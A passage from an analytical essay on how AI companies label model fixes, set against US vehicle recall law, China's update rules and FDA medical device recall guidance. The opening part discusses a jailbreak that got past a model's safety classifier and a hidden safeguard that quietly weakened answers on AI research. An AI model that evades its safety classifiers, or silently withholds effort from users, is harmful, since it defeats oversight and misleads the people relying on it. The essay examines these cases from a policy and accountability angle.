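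Anthropic and the government judged the safeguards by different standards. Anthropic looked at what the jailbreak had let through, and its tests are good evidence that this was ordinary. The government seems to have looked at what the safeguards were blocking. Tests on weaker models can't resolve that concern, because they don't show whether a variation on the jailbreak would have extracted something worse. The best evidence on this comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that tested both the old and the new safeguards. Anthropic says the center's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong", but the public has only Anthropic's account of this.

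Anthropic then worked with the government to train a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also interrupts harmless coding and debugging more often than the old one. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic also proposed a scale for rating how serious a jailbreak is.

A company can sensibly fix a product while denying that it was broken, especially when the product is off the market and a fix will help bring it back. The patch is therefore poor evidence that Anthropic privately thought the old classifier was inadequate. The government could answer that Anthropic built the new classifier in under three weeks, so a stronger safeguard had been feasible all along. But the new classifier, though better at stopping one jailbreak, is worse for people doing ordinary programming. If the jailbreak was as minor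 as Anthropic maintains, the old classifier may have struck a better balance.

### What each word concedes

A company that calls an update an "improvement" is not admitting that the earlier version was defective. The word isn't reliable evidence that the new version is better either, since OpenAI used it for the GPT-4o update that it began to withdraw three days later.

A company that calls a problem a "bug" concedes that the product departed from its own design. Anthropic's deleted reasoning fits this description, and so does OpenAI's accidental cut to the Extended setting. xAI made a similar concession when it cited an "unauthorized modification," but it also blamed whoever made the change. All three resemble manufacturing defects in injury law, for which makers are strictly liable. Companies seem comfortable saying "bug" anyway, probably because it implies that the design was sound and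 that the fix ended the problem.

Admitting to a wrong tradeoff sounds milder than admitting to a bug, but it concedes more. The company is saying that it saw two options, understood the drawbacks of each and picked the worse one. That comes close to admitting there was a "reasonable alternative design", which a plaintiff has to show in a design defect case. Anthropic could use the phrase with little legal risk because neither slower reasoning nor a hidden limit on AI research was likely to injure anyone. A provider whose assistant had given a child the wrong dose of medicine would have good reason to avoid the phrase.

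In the main dosing example, where unsafe doses rose from 1 to 6 in 1,000, a candid provider would probably call the problem a "bug" if a coding error had caused the rise. In variant B, the rate never rose, but the provider had launched without a filter that would have halved it, perhaps to keep answers fast. A candid provider would call that a "tradeoff", which helps a plaintiff more than "bug" does, even though the product in variant B performed as promised.

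A company that announces a "safeguard update" says that the protection changed but not why. Frequent updates may be routine maintenance, since attackers keep finding new methods. But Anthropic used this kind of language both for a policy it had publicly apologised for and for a classifier it built while insisting that the old one had no real flaw.

These cases are a skewed sample, because in each one outsiders had complained before the company gave its full account. OpenAI caught the o4-mini problem itself and mentioned it in one sentence of the release notes. A company that fixes a fault before outsiders notice may never have to decide what to call it.

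| Case | What changed | Who raised it | What the company first said | What it later called it | Time from change to full explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Model weights | Some testers before launch, then users | "Improvements" | "The wrong call" | 8 days |
| Grok, May 2025 | System prompt | Users and reporters | Nothing for more than a day | "Unauthorized modification" | Under 2 days |
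| Grok, July 2025 | Instructions added by other code | Users | Musk promised a better Grok | "Deprecated code" | About 3 days |
| Claude Code, March–April 2026 | Default effort, session software, system prompt | Users | Explained the first change inside the tool | "Wrong tradeoff" and "bug" | 50, 28 and 7 days |
| Fable 5's hidden safeguard, June 2026 | Hidden weakening, replaced by a visible handover to another model | Readers of the system card | Defended it in the system card | "Wrong tradeoff"; in the changelog, "updated" | 2 days |
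| Fable 5's suspension, June 2026 | Safety classifier | Amazon researchers | "Narrow, non-universal" jailbreak | "Borderline case" | 18 days from the suspension |

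## Vehicle recall law and over-the-air updates

AI companies choose their own words for a fix, but for carmakers that sell in the United States, the law sets out what they must do about a dangerous fault and even some of the words they must use. Cars are also a close physical equivalent of a hosted AI model, because manufacturers can now change how a car steers, brakes or warns its driver with an over-the-air update, a software change sent remotely.

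### The duties in the Safety Act

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) enforces the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act (the Safety Act). A manufacturer must start a recall if its vehicles have a defect that poses an unreasonable risk to safety, or if they do not meet a federal safety standard. The recall procedure has four steps.

1. The manufacturer reports the problem to NHTSA within five working days after it "knew or should have known" about it, as NHTSA (2021) reminded Tesla in a letter. The report describes the defect and the risk, estimates what share of the vehicles have the defect and gives the history that led to the decision.
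2. The manufacturer writes to registered owners by first-class mail within 60 days of that report. NHTSA's *Defect and Noncompliance Notification* (2022) prescribes much of the letter, down to a red label on the envelope. In a defect recall, the letter has to state that the company "has decided that a defect which relates to motor vehicle safety exists".
3. The manufacturer normally fixes the vehicles free of charge, by repairing them, replacing them or refunding the price less depreciation.
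4. The manufacturer may not sell vehicles with the defect until it has fixed them, and it sends NHTSA quarterly reports on its progress, according to NHTSA's *Vehicle May Fail to Stop at Stop Sign* (2022).

The words "should have known" mean that the five days can start before anyone at the company has formally decided there is a defect. A manufacturer can't postpone the deadline by leaving its crash data unread.

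If a manufacturer won't act, NHTSA can investigate and order a recall, but it must then show that the defect exists and poses an unreasonable risk. It can demand documents during the investigation. In 2021, a company that failed to respond faced a penalty of up to $22,992 per violation per day, capped at about $115 million for a related series of violations.

### Quiet repairs through dealers

Carmakers could fix faults quietly long before they could update cars remotely. They could send dealers a technical service bulletin, a notice explaining how to deal with a known problem. If the problem was a safety defect, dealers could repair the cars of owners who complained while other owners kept driving, unaware of the defect.

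Until 2000, NHTSA relied mainly on these bulletins and owners' complaints to spot defects, according to NHTSA's *Early Warning Reporting, Foreign Defect Reporting, and Motor Vehicle and Equipment Recall* (2013). Congress decided that year this was not enough, and larger manufacturers now send NHTSA quarterly data on deaths, injuries, complaints and warranty claims.

An over-the-air update is a better repair than a bulletin because it can reach nearly every affected car within months. But it gives owners less warning, since they don't visit a dealer or see a replaced part and may have no reason to ask what was wrong with the car.

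### Two decisions in two weeks

In the autumn of 2021, NHTSA considered two updates that Tesla had sent without a recall. It declined to investigate one and demanded that Tesla explain the other.

In May 2019 Tesla began sending the first update to some Model S and Model X cars. Owners noticed that their cars had less range and took longer to charge. In September 2019 Edward Chen petitioned NHTSA for a defect investigation. According to NHTSA's *Denial of petition for a defect investigation*, he alleged that Tesla had issued the updates in response to an "alarming number of car fires". If Chen was right, Tesla had addressed a fire risk by reducing the capacity of its customers' batteries, and it should have reported that risk.

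NHTSA denied the petition (DP19-005) on 28 September 2021. NHTSA's *Battery Management Software Updates* (2021) reports that the new software could limit the battery's maximum voltage in cars whose owners had often used Tesla's fast chargers, which put more stress on the battery. Tesla had sold about 61,781 of the cars concerned in the United States, and the limit had become active in about 2,062 of them. NHTSA had received 59 complaints, none of which reported a fire. Of the 52 owners who complained about lost range, 30 had cars with the limit active. Later updates restored some or all of the lost capacity.

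Chen had cited five fires. Two of them, both in China in early 2019, involved parked cars that had nearly full batteries, had just been fast-charged, and had a history of fast charging. The other three did not fit that pattern. Of the two American cars, one had never used a fast charger and was moving when it caught fire, and the other had a fire that started outside the battery. NHTSA concluded that it was unlikely ever to order a recall, because there had been no fires related to fast charging in the United States and none anywhere since May 2019.

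The second half of that reason is weak. Tesla began sending the update in May 2019, so one would also expect no fires after that date if the update had fixed a real defect. The absence of American fires before that date is better evidence, although only a couple of thousand American cars had been charged hard enough to trigger the limit. NHTSA left open the possibility of returning to the matter if it learned more. It made no finding on why Tesla had sent the update, which was the subject of Chen's main allegation.

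On 12 October, two weeks later, NHTSA wrote to Tesla about the second update. Tesla had sent it in late September to help cars detect flashing emergency lights in the dark, warn the driver and adjust their speed. NHTSA was already investigating crashes in which Teslas using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, had hit parked emergency vehicles. Transport Topics' *US Regulators Seek Answers From Tesla Over Lack of Recall* reports that 17 people had been injured and one killed in about a dozen crashes.

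NHTSA told Tesla that manufacturers must file a recall notice when they send an over-the-air update that "mitigates a defect that poses an unreasonable risk". It asked Tesla which incidents had motivated its update and whether it intended to file a recall. If not, Tesla had to explain why. NHTSA also asked Tesla to assess, for each crash under investigation, whether the outcome would have been different if the car had already had the update.

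Asking whether a patch would have prevented earlier crashes is a good way to classify it, because the question ties the patch to harm that has already happened. A patch that would have prevented several crashes is hard to describe as a convenience feature. But this doesn't prove that it fixes a defect, since better night vision would prevent some crashes in any car, and a car without it is not necessarily unreasonably dangerous.

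The two decisions are consistent because NHTSA treated the updates differently based on risk. It had found no comparable American fires behind the battery update, while the emergency-light update followed a series of American crashes. Tesla delivered both updates remotely and filed no recall for either, so neither fact can explain the different treatment. Whether a fix needs a recall depends on the risk it addresses, regardless of how it reaches the car.

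NHTSA did not conclude in the letter that the emergency-light update was an undeclared recall. Philip Koopman, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, told reporters that every company sending updates now risked being told weeks later that one of them had been a "stealth recall".

### Tesla's software recalls

The next case involved software that worked as Tesla intended. In October 2020 Tesla gave testers of its "Full Self-Driving" software a "rolling stop" option, which let a car pass a stop sign at up to 5.6 miles per hour. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) lists the conditions, including an all-way stop, good visibility and no moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists detected nearby. Tesla met NHTSA twice in January 2022 and decided on 20 January to recall 53,822 cars and switch the feature off. It knew of no crash or injury. AI companies would call this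 a tradeoff rather than a bug, but Tesla still had to tell owners that their cars had a defect.

In *NHTSA forces Tesla to turn off rolling stop option in FSD prototype*, the blogger Brad Templeton called the agency's action "a very bad new power for NHTSA". The objection has some force, since human drivers often roll through stop signs. But doing so is illegal, and a software feature spreads the practice to every car that has it.

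A year later, NHTSA and Tesla disagreed openly. On 25 January 2023, NHTSA raised concerns about how the Full Self-Driving software behaved in four situations, including yellow lights and turn-only lanes, and asked Tesla to file a recall. On 7 February, Tesla agreed to recall 362,758 cars. Tesla wrote in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-085* (2023) that it was acting "out of an abundance of caution" and "while not concurring with the agency's analysis". It described manoeuvres that "could potentially infringe upon local traffic laws or customs". NHTSA was blunter, saying in a statement quoted by ArenaEV, a website about electric cars, that the software had "led to an unreasonable risk to motor vehicle safety". Tesla also described the remedy as "improvements", so a company can file a defect report and still use the language of an upgrade.

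The largest of these recalls grew out of the investigation into crashes with emergency vehicles. NHTSA eventually identified 211 crashes in which the front of a Tesla on Autopilot hit a vehicle or obstacle in its path. Thirteen of them were fatal, killing 14 people. In December 2023 Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars, again without agreeing with NHTSA's analysis. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023) concedes only that Autopilot's controls "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse" in some circumstances, and mentions nine possibly related warranty claims. Warranty claims are not crashes, but someone who read only Tesla's report would have little idea of the harm NHTSA had found.

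A recall in May 2026 did not require showing an unreasonable risk, because the cars violated a federal standard. In 218,868 Teslas running software version 2026.8.6, the rear camera image could appear late when the driver shifted into reverse, according to NHTSA's *Rearview Camera Image May Not Display/FMVSS 111* (2026). Tesla had already released the fix when NHTSA acknowledged the recall on 5 May, and it planned to mail letters to owners on 3 July. The recall identifies the affected cars partly by software version, much as a notice about an AI model could identify a snapshot.

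### Recalls that concede nothing

In its *Important Safety Recall* letter, Tesla told owners of cars in the 2023 Full Self-Driving recall that it "has decided that a defect, which relates to motor vehicle safety exists". The letter did not mention that Tesla disagreed with NHTSA.

Tesla had to write that. Under section 577.8 of NHTSA's regulations, an owner letter may not state or imply that there is no defect, that the defect is unrelated to safety or that the owner's vehicle doesn't have it. The exceptions are narrow. A manufacturer may add that not every vehicle in the recall necessarily has the defect. If NHTSA orders a recall and the manufacturer challenges the order in court, a provisional letter tells owners about the challenge and summarises the manufacturer's evidence. A manufacturer that recalls voluntarily can't present its case to owners this way.

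NHTSA once proposed also banning disclaimers in the reports that manufacturers send to the agency. Most of the industry objected. Honda argued that disclaimers let manufacturers and the agency compromise and avoid litigation. The lawyer Stephen Selander warned that manufacturers might refuse to recall vehicles if that meant admitting a defect they would later deny in an injury case. Toyota and carmakers' trade groups also argued that the ban would compel speech in violation of the First Amendment. Advocates, a safety group, supported the ban because it thought disclaimers confused the public record.

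In 2013 NHTSA dropped the proposal, reasoning that consumers rarely see these reports and that a quick, free repair helps drivers more than a long court fight. It did clarify that the rules on owner letters apply whenever a manufacturer files a report, even if the manufacturer denies there is a defect.

The compromise gets drivers a quick repair but leaves an ambiguous record. A recall is good evidence that NHTSA was worried, or that the manufacturer expected it to be, but much weaker evidence of what the manufacturer believed. Tesla had taken a similar position in 2021, when it refused to recall about 135,000 cars whose touchscreens could go dark. It gave in a month later, after NHTSA moved towards a public hearing and a court case, but still maintained that there was no safety threat, as the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. asks Tesla why it failed to file recall notices* recounts. The rules of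 evidence determine how a plaintiff can use a recall in court.

### Whether the remedy worked

Sending an update is easier than showing that it fixed the problem. When Tesla announced the Full Self-Driving recall, an expert quoted by Fortune (2023) questioned whether NHTSA would require tests of the update before its release. The agency replied that it works closely with manufacturers on their remedies.

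The Autopilot remedy made alerts more prominent, added checks on driver attention and suspended drivers who repeatedly ignored the alerts. By the third quarter of 2024, Tesla had remedied 1,982,431 of the recalled cars, or about 98%, according to NHTSA (2025). Few recalls that require a dealer visit are likely to reach that rate.

By then NHTSA had already opened an inquiry into whether the remedy worked. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists 20 crashes of cars that had the update installed. In preliminary tests with the cabin camera covered, the agency's engineers could not find a difference in when the warnings began between the old and new versions. One part of the remedy, a simpler way of switching Autopilot on, was optional for cars already on the road, and drivers who chose it could switch back, even while driving.

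Twenty crashes among two million cars do not prove that the remedy failed, because it might have prevented many others. Judging whether it worked requires the crash rate per mile before and after the update, so NHTSA asked Tesla for mileage with and without the remedy.

NHTSA also asked about two updates that Tesla had left out of the recall, one meant to reduce crashes caused by hydroplaning and the other to reduce high-speed collisions in turn lanes. NHTSA had raised both problems with Tesla before the recall. It asked how many crashes Tesla had expected each update to prevent, how many each had prevented, and why Tesla had not included them. A company can therefore file a recall for part of a problem and handle the rest through ordinary updates, though the regulator may later question that choice.

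### Is "recall" the right word?

To most people, a recall means returning a product, but a Tesla owner may get a recall letter weeks after a software update has fixed the car. The 2023 letter said owners who already had the new software could disregard it. In China, where regulators also treat such updates as recalls, drivers have been unsure whether they must return their cars or can claim a refund, according to The Standard's *China mandates regulatory approvals for autonomous driving software upgrades*. The word "recall" can also make a small software change sound as serious as a faulty airbag.

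These complaints about the word "recall" are fair, but they don't justify dropping the duties attached to it. Transport Topics points out that a public recall lets owners check that their car has the fix and lets used-car buyers find out what was wrong. In the Autopilot recall, nearly 49,000 cars still lacked the remedy after nine months. The recall also gave NHTSA a defined remedy to test, and the agency's inquiry would have been harder if Tesla had sent the same changes as an unexplained update. A different name, such as "safety correction", would resolve the complaints and keep these benefits.

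### China's rules against hiding defects

China has dealt more directly with updates that conceal defects. On 25 February 2025, its industry ministry and market regulator, the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR), issued a joint notice on recalls and over-the-air updates for cars with driver assistance (law firm CMS, *MIIT and SAMR Further Strengthening the Administration of Automobile Product Admission, Recall*). The Standard reported that the rules aimed to stop carmakers using updates to hide defects or avoid liability. A company that sends an update to remove a defect must also immediately stop making and selling the defective cars.

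In August 2025, SAMR (2025) published a draft notice that would prohibit companies from sending updates without first filing them with the authorities, sending software they have not fully tested, or using updates to conceal defects.

The filing requirement may matter more than the prohibition, because a regulator can hardly enforce a ban on disguised recalls if it sees only the updates that companies choose to call recalls. By the end of 2024, carmakers had reported 4,047 update campaigns to SAMR, according to Wang (2025), in *两部门发文加强智能网联汽车产品准入和召回管理*. They carried out 19 recalls by remote update in 2024, covering about 4.1 million of the 11.2 million cars recalled in China that year. SAMR can therefore compare the recalls with many updates that were not recalls. By contrast, Tesla's cars already had the emergency-light update when NHTSA had to ask the company what had prompted it.

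The Chinese rules also cover cases where the software's fault is hard to identify precisely. In September 2025 the electric-car maker Xiaomi updated 116,887 of its SU7 cars under the recall rules, Insurance Journal (2025) reported. SAMR had found that the car's highway driving assistant might give too little warning, or perform poorly, in extreme situations.

### The dosing example under vehicle law

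The Safety Act does not cover chatbots, but its test gives a fairly clear answer in the main dosing example. The rate of unsafe doses had risen sixfold and a family had reported an injury, so the question NHTSA put to Tesla would apply, which is whether the new filter would have stopped the answer the family received. If so, the provider would probably owe a recall notice within five working days of measuring the higher rate, whatever its release note called the patch. Variant B is harder. No family had reported an injury, as with the battery update, but Tesla knew of no injuries from rolling stops either. The answer would depend on whether 1 unsafe dose in 1,000 is an unreasonable risk in an assistant that parents use for children's medicine, and publishing the rate would not settle that.

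## Medical devices: recall, enhancement and changes approved in advance

Under vehicle law, publishing the rate of 1 unsafe dose in 1,000 would not settle whether the dosing assistant had a defect. It would do much to settle the question under US medical device law, because the FDA judges a device largely by what its maker has promised. The agency explained how it does this in its 2014 guidance on recalls and enhancements, which it still listed as final in May 2026. The guidance is not binding, but it directly addresses when fixing a device amounts to admitting that something was wrong with it.

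### Where the FDA draws the line

The FDA treats a fix as a recall only if the device already violated the law. An enhancement improves a device's performance or quality without remedying a violation. The FDA counts changes that make a compliant device safer as enhancements, so a maker can improve safety without conceding anything about the earlier version.

A device can violate the law by performing worse than its maker represents. The FDA's main example is a blood test represented as 95% sensitive, meaning it detects a substance in 95 of every 100 samples that contain it. Two years after launch, the maker finds that sensitivity has slipped to 90% and restores it to 95%. The FDA would generally consider this a recall, and it puts "improve" in quotation marks when describing the fix. If sensitivity had stayed at 95% and the maker had raised it to 98%, the change would be an enhancement.

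The size of the gain doesn't determine whether a change is an enhancement. If a maker raised sensitivity from 95% to 100%, it would prevent 50 missed results in every 1,000 positive samples, as many as the recall does, but the change would still be an enhancement.

The FDA gives three more pairs of this kind:

| Device | Enhancement | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Infusion pump software | Users ask for larger displays | The pump fails to display drug delivery settings as represented |
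| Implant with a 5-year battery | A new supplier's battery lasts 5.5 years | Batteries fail early and contribute to patient harm |
| Electrosurgical hand piece that is hard to guide | The difficulty doesn't change the risk | The difficulty contributes to serious injuries, and the hand piece doesn't perform as represented |

The hand piece is the most instructive of these examples because in both versions users make much the same complaint and the maker responds with a new hand piece. The versions differ in what the maker finds when it investigates. A surgeon who received the replacement could not tell from the hand piece alone whether it was a recall, just as an outsider can't tell the dosing example from variant B.

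The FDA does not treat fixing a product before release as a recall. It calls this a "stock recovery", which applies only if the product has not left the maker's direct control and the maker has not released any of it for sale or use. A deployed, hosted AI model would not qualify, even though it never leaves its company's servers, because it has already been released for use.

### Reports and retained records

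Congress created the duty to report fixes in 1990 because device makers were correcting products without telling the FDA, or were telling it late. Under the current rule, eCFR's *Reports of corrections and removals*, a maker has 10 working days to report a fix made because of a risk to health. The report describes what led to the fix, any illness or injury, and the number of devices affected. "Risk to health" includes harm that is temporary or reversible.

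If there is no such risk, the maker doesn't have to report the fix, but it must keep a record of it, including a justification for not reporting it, for two years beyond the device's expected life. FDA said in *Medical Devices; Reports of Corrections and Removals* (1997) that it would use these records to check makers' decisions.

The 10 days run from the start of the fix, whereas a carmaker's five days run from when it knew or should have known of the defect. The FDA wrote in 1997 that a correction starts when the firm makes the first contact, internal or external, that sets it in motion. A maker that knows of a fault and does nothing therefore owes no report under this rule, although it must separately report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions. *Medical Device Recall or Product Enhancement?* (Shapiro, 2013) reports that some FDA district offices have counted from when a firm decides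 that it needs a recall or becomes aware of the need. Shapiro, a device lawyer, called that reading "legally questionable". That reading would at least remove an incentive to put off a fix.

The FDA also concluded that when a software maker sends customers a "bug list" of known problems, the list could be a correction if it amounts to relabelling the device, and that the maker would have to report it if the purpose was to reduce a risk to health. By the same reasoning, a release note could be reportable even if the code stayed the same.

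### Whether a report is an admission

During the 1990s rulemaking, one commenter worried that a maker might admit product liability just by reporting a fix made because of a "risk to health". The FDA responded by adding a clause under which filing a report is not necessarily an admission that the device played a part in a death or serious injury, and the maker may deny that it is one. The rule on reports of deaths, injuries and malfunctions has a similar clause that also covers the maker and its employees, reprinted in FindLaw's *When I submit a report, does the information in my report constitute*.

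The commenter had asked for a way to disclaim any admission of a risk to health, but the clause covers only whether the device caused harm. A maker can report a correction and still deny that its device injured a particular patient. It will find it harder to deny that the device was performing below its specification if it gave that as the reason for the fix.

### The 2013 draft and what the FDA dropped

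The FDA had wanted makers to report more fixes. In its February 2013 draft, it wrote that a maker had to report a change meant to reduce a risk to health "even if your change is not a recall" (quoted in Samp and Andrews, 2013, *Comments of the Washington Legal Foundation to the Food and Drug Administration*). Its examples included adding a warning to a label and changing a design to improve safety. This would have let the FDA learn of safety improvements without treating the older devices as unlawful.

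Arrowsmith (2013) reported that the trade group AdvaMed asked the FDA to withdraw the draft, and that the device maker Boston Scientific argued that "correction" already had a negative connotation that would spread to ordinary improvements. Samp and Andrews, lawyers at a group that campaigns for free enterprise, argued that makers would have to report nearly everything except cosmetic changes, because better performance usually means less risk. They accepted that the FDA's reading of its own regulation was plausible, but said it contradicted the agency's 1997 position and so needed a formal rulemaking. Shapiro thought the FDA lacked legal authority and suspected that it wanted the reports to demand new marketing applications.

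Javitt (2013), in *FDA's Device Recall Guidance*, made the best argument about safety. She imagined a maker that reads about an accident with a competitor's device and adds a warning to its own, which has hurt nobody. Under the draft guidance, the maker would have had to report the warning as a correction, casting doubt on the devices it had already sold, so some makers might leave the warning out. The FDA had partly addressed this by letting a maker label its report as an enhancement, which the agency would not treat as a recall if it agreed. Javitt doubted this would be reliable, because an official in a district office could still decide that the change was a recall.

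The FDA received 111 comments in 14 responses, according to its webinar slides, and dropped the requirement. The final guidance states that enhancements do not require a report, which the law firm Morgan Lewis called its most notable revision. Gaffney (2014) pointed out in *Recall or Removal?* that the FDA also deleted a line under which makers might have had to report corrections that were not recalls. The agency did not concede the legal point. Its notice of the final version explained only that it had removed some content because it did not add clarity and sometimes caused confusion.

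The guidance did not change the regulation. Under eCFR's *General Provisions*, a maker can leave an improvement unreported only if the change neither lowers a health risk from the device nor remedies a violation. But the guidance counts safety improvements to compliant devices as enhancements and exempts all enhancements from reporting. So it seems that a maker that updates compliant devices in the field to make them safer must report the update under the regulation but not under the guidance.

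Samp and Andrews offered a way to reconcile the two. In 1997 the FDA defined "risk to health" to match its two more serious classes of recall, so a manufacturer that makes a safe device slightly safer may not be reducing a "risk to health". This argument works for minor risks but less well for devices that occasionally do serious harm, because the definition includes cases where the probability of serious harm is remote.

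### Security patches

Security patches don't fit these categories well, because makers send them often and usually before anyone has exploited the weakness. Makers can't call them "routine servicing", which is exempt from reporting, because a patch is an identical repair to multiple units, and the FDA excludes those.

In its 2016 guidance on cybersecurity for devices already on the market, the FDA solved most of this problem by treating routine security updates as a type of enhancement. Makers don't have to report them if the remaining risk of patient harm is acceptably low. If it isn't, the fix is reportable, but the FDA said it did not intend to enforce the requirement if there were no known deaths or serious injuries from the vulnerability and the maker told customers about it within 30 days, fixed it within 60, and belonged to a group that shares information about such threats.

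This is a sensible trade, because the maker avoids a formal report only if it tells its customers and acts quickly. It would also suit jailbreaks of AI models, but a company would first have to decide whether the remaining risk was acceptable. Anthropic and the US government disagreed about this in the case of Fable 5.

### Changes authorised in advance

Makers of AI devices also generally need new authorisation for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, and retraining a model to improve it often could. In December 2022 Congress let the FDA authorise such changes in advance, through a predetermined change control plan that the maker submits with its application for the device. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes the plan's three parts.

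1. The description of modifications lists each planned change and the performance the maker expects from it. It also states how often updates will come, whether software will make them automatically, and whether every device will get the same version.
2. The modification protocol explains how the maker will manage its data, retrain the model, test the result and send out the update. It sets the pass marks before any retraining takes place.
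3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the maker will control the risks.

A maker could use a plan to retrain a model on more data of the same kind, accept images from another brand of scanner, or adapt the device for a subgroup of the patients it already serves. The maker can't use a plan to change the device's intended use, and the FDA thinks most changes to the conditions or patients the device is for would be too hard to assess beforehand. The agency also wants a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test, so "improvements to health answers" would not qualify.

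The maker can then carry out the planned changes without applying again. A change outside the plan falls under the ordinary rules, and a significant one probably needs a new application. The plan's pass marks bind the maker much as its performance claims do. If the maker departs from the plan, for example by releasing an update that missed its pass mark, the device generally becomes unlawful and the FDA can seize it or go to court.

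The FDA recommends that makers tell users that the device has a plan for changes approved in advance, describe changes as they make them, and summarize the device's current performance. Few chatbot companies disclose that much about changes to existing models, as Abraham and Bucknall's scorecard showed.

The FDA issued the current version of the guidance on 18 August 2025, according to Yoo (2025). The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends the same three parts. It also explains when a change still requires a new submission, according to the lawyers Brown and Szewczyk in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025). The EU AI Act has a comparable rule for changes that a provider determines in advance.

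Making a planned change is not an implied admission of a defect, because the FDA authorised the old version and the limits of the new one at the same time. When the maker retrains the model and its accuracy rises, the update alone does not show that the earlier model was unlawful.

The plan probably doesn't spare a maker a recall if its device has got worse. The FDA allows planned changes that "maintain" safety and effectiveness, so a plan might well cover retraining a model whose accuracy drops when hospitals start seeing different patients, and the maker wouldn't need a new application. But the FDA considers separately whether a change needs an application and whether it is a recall, and a device that has slipped below the accuracy its maker claimed is generally in violation. A maker that retrained a model from 90% back to the claimed 95% would probably be conducting a recall, even if it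 followed its plan exactly.

### How often makers recall AI devices

The main count of AI device recalls comes from *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, published by Lee, Kramer and colleagues in August 2025. In November 2024, they searched the FDA's recall database for the 950 AI devices the agency had cleared. Sixty devices, or 6.3%, had at least one recall, with 182 recall events in total, an average of three each.

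Errors in diagnosis or measurement led to 109 of the recalls, and delays or loss of function led to another 44. Lee and colleagues found that 43.4% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, about double the rate reported for all devices cleared by the same route. Some of that gap may be an artefact, because many AI devices are new, and a device cleared in 2023 could only have had early recalls by November 2024.

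They also compared devices by how their makers had tested them. Recalled devices with no reported clinical validation averaged 3.4 recalls each, against 1.9 for those validated on past data and 2.0 for those tested in prospective trials. After adjusting for factors such as the maker's type and the year of clearance, they estimated that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high without validation (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). The association is substantial, but the study can't show that testing would have prevented the recalls. Publicly traded companies made 53.2% of the devices but had 91.8% of the recalls, which may partly reflect how many units they sell or how carefully they report.

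The study counts each pairing of a recall number and a device as one event, so a single fault that affected several products counts several times. Another 27 recalls concerned physical or biochemical hazards, which probably had little to do with the AI. The most important limitation for judging patches is that Lee and colleagues excluded software updates that makers had not labelled as recalls. If a maker wrongly called a correction an enhancement, it would be missing from the data. The 6.3% therefore measures only how often makers acknowledged a fault through a recall, not how often they fixed one. The count is also already out of date, since more than 1,250 AI devices had been authorised by 2025, according to a slide hosted by the National Academies.

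### Makers that promise little

A standard based on what makers promise favours those that promise little. Suppose a rival blood test also detects 95% of positive samples at launch, but its maker claims only 85%. If detection falls to 90%, the test misses 50 more of every 1,000 positive samples, just as the first test did. Yet the rival's maker can restore it to 95% and call the change an enhancement, because the test never fell below 85%.

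The FDA's draft might have covered this case. In the draft, as quoted in Gaffney's *Industry Slams Device Recall Guidance, Highlighting Perceived Flaws* (2013), a rising failure rate "would indicate a failure to perform as intended". In the final version, it "may suggest" a failure to perform "as represented". The final wording is more lenient toward makers that promise less than they intend their devices to do. The FDA may not have meant much by the change, since its webinar slides on the final guidance still used "as intended".

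Device law has other protections against makers promising too little accuracy. Nearly all AI devices reach the market by a route called 510(k), in which the maker must show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. A maker that claimed far less accuracy than its competitors might struggle to show this, although the route doesn't require prospective tests on patients. Poor quality control and misleading labelling are violations however little accuracy the maker promised. Labelling can include the maker's web pages, so a company can't make modest claims in the manual and bold ones online.

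Chatbot companies face no equivalent of these checks in most uses. They choose which error rates to publish, if any. If a regulator applied the FDA's test to them unchanged, a provider that had published an error rate of 1 in 1,000 would have to conduct a recall if the rate rose to 6 in 1,000, while a competitor with the same fault and no published figure would not. The sensible remedy is to require companies to state a level of performance, because otherwise they would have a reason to stop publishing their results.

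### The dosing example under device law

The FDA regulates software as a device if its maker intends it for purposes such as diagnosis or treatment. The maker of a general-purpose chatbot can usually deny that intent. But suppose the provider had sold its assistant as a device for working out children's doses, with the FDA's authorisation and a stated rate of 1 unsafe dose in 1,000.

The main example is then a recall. The assistant's error rate rose from 1 in 1,000 to 6 in 1,000, and the patch restored the promised rate, as in the case of the blood test that fell to 90%. The FDA gives an even closer example, in which an infusion pump's software miscalculated and patients received too little. The FDA would generally treat the corrected software as a recall. The provider would have to report within 10 working days of starting the fix, since a wrong dose can seriously harm a child. It would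 also have to describe what led to the fix, so the FDA would probably learn of the rise to 6 in 1,000 even though the release note said only "improvements to health answers". The patch would be a recall, and the provider would have to report it, even if no child had been hurt.

Variant B is an enhancement, because the assistant already performed as represented and the patch improved it. The guidance does not require the provider to report the change, but there is a good argument that the regulation does, since the filter's whole purpose was to reduce unsafe doses. A cautious provider would report the change and state that the assistant had met its specification throughout, or at least record its reasons for not reporting.

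The provider could also have put the filter in a change control plan before launch, with a pass mark for unsafe doses and a limit on how many safe answers it could block. In variant B, the provider could have added the filter without a new application. In the main example, the plan might have removed the need for an application, but the provider would still have had to carry out the recall.

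## Publishing security flaws without admitting fault

The FDA's view that a routine security patch is an enhancement would surprise few people in the software industry. Microsoft publishes a list of newly fixed flaws in its products on the second Tuesday of every month, and hardly anyone takes the list as an admission that Windows was defective.

### How a flaw becomes public

The procedure behind such lists is called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker can exploit. Researchers and software companies fought for years over whether to publish vulnerabilities, and this was the compromise:

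1. A researcher reports the vulnerability privately, either to the company or to a coordinator. The best-known coordinator, CERT/CC at Carnegie Mellon University, has taken reports since 1988.
2. The researcher keeps the flaw out of public view for a limited time, usually a few months, while the company works on a fix. Google's Project Zero, a team that also looks for flaws in other companies' software, normally allows 90 days. The researcher can still warn other affected companies in private.
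3. The company releases the fix.
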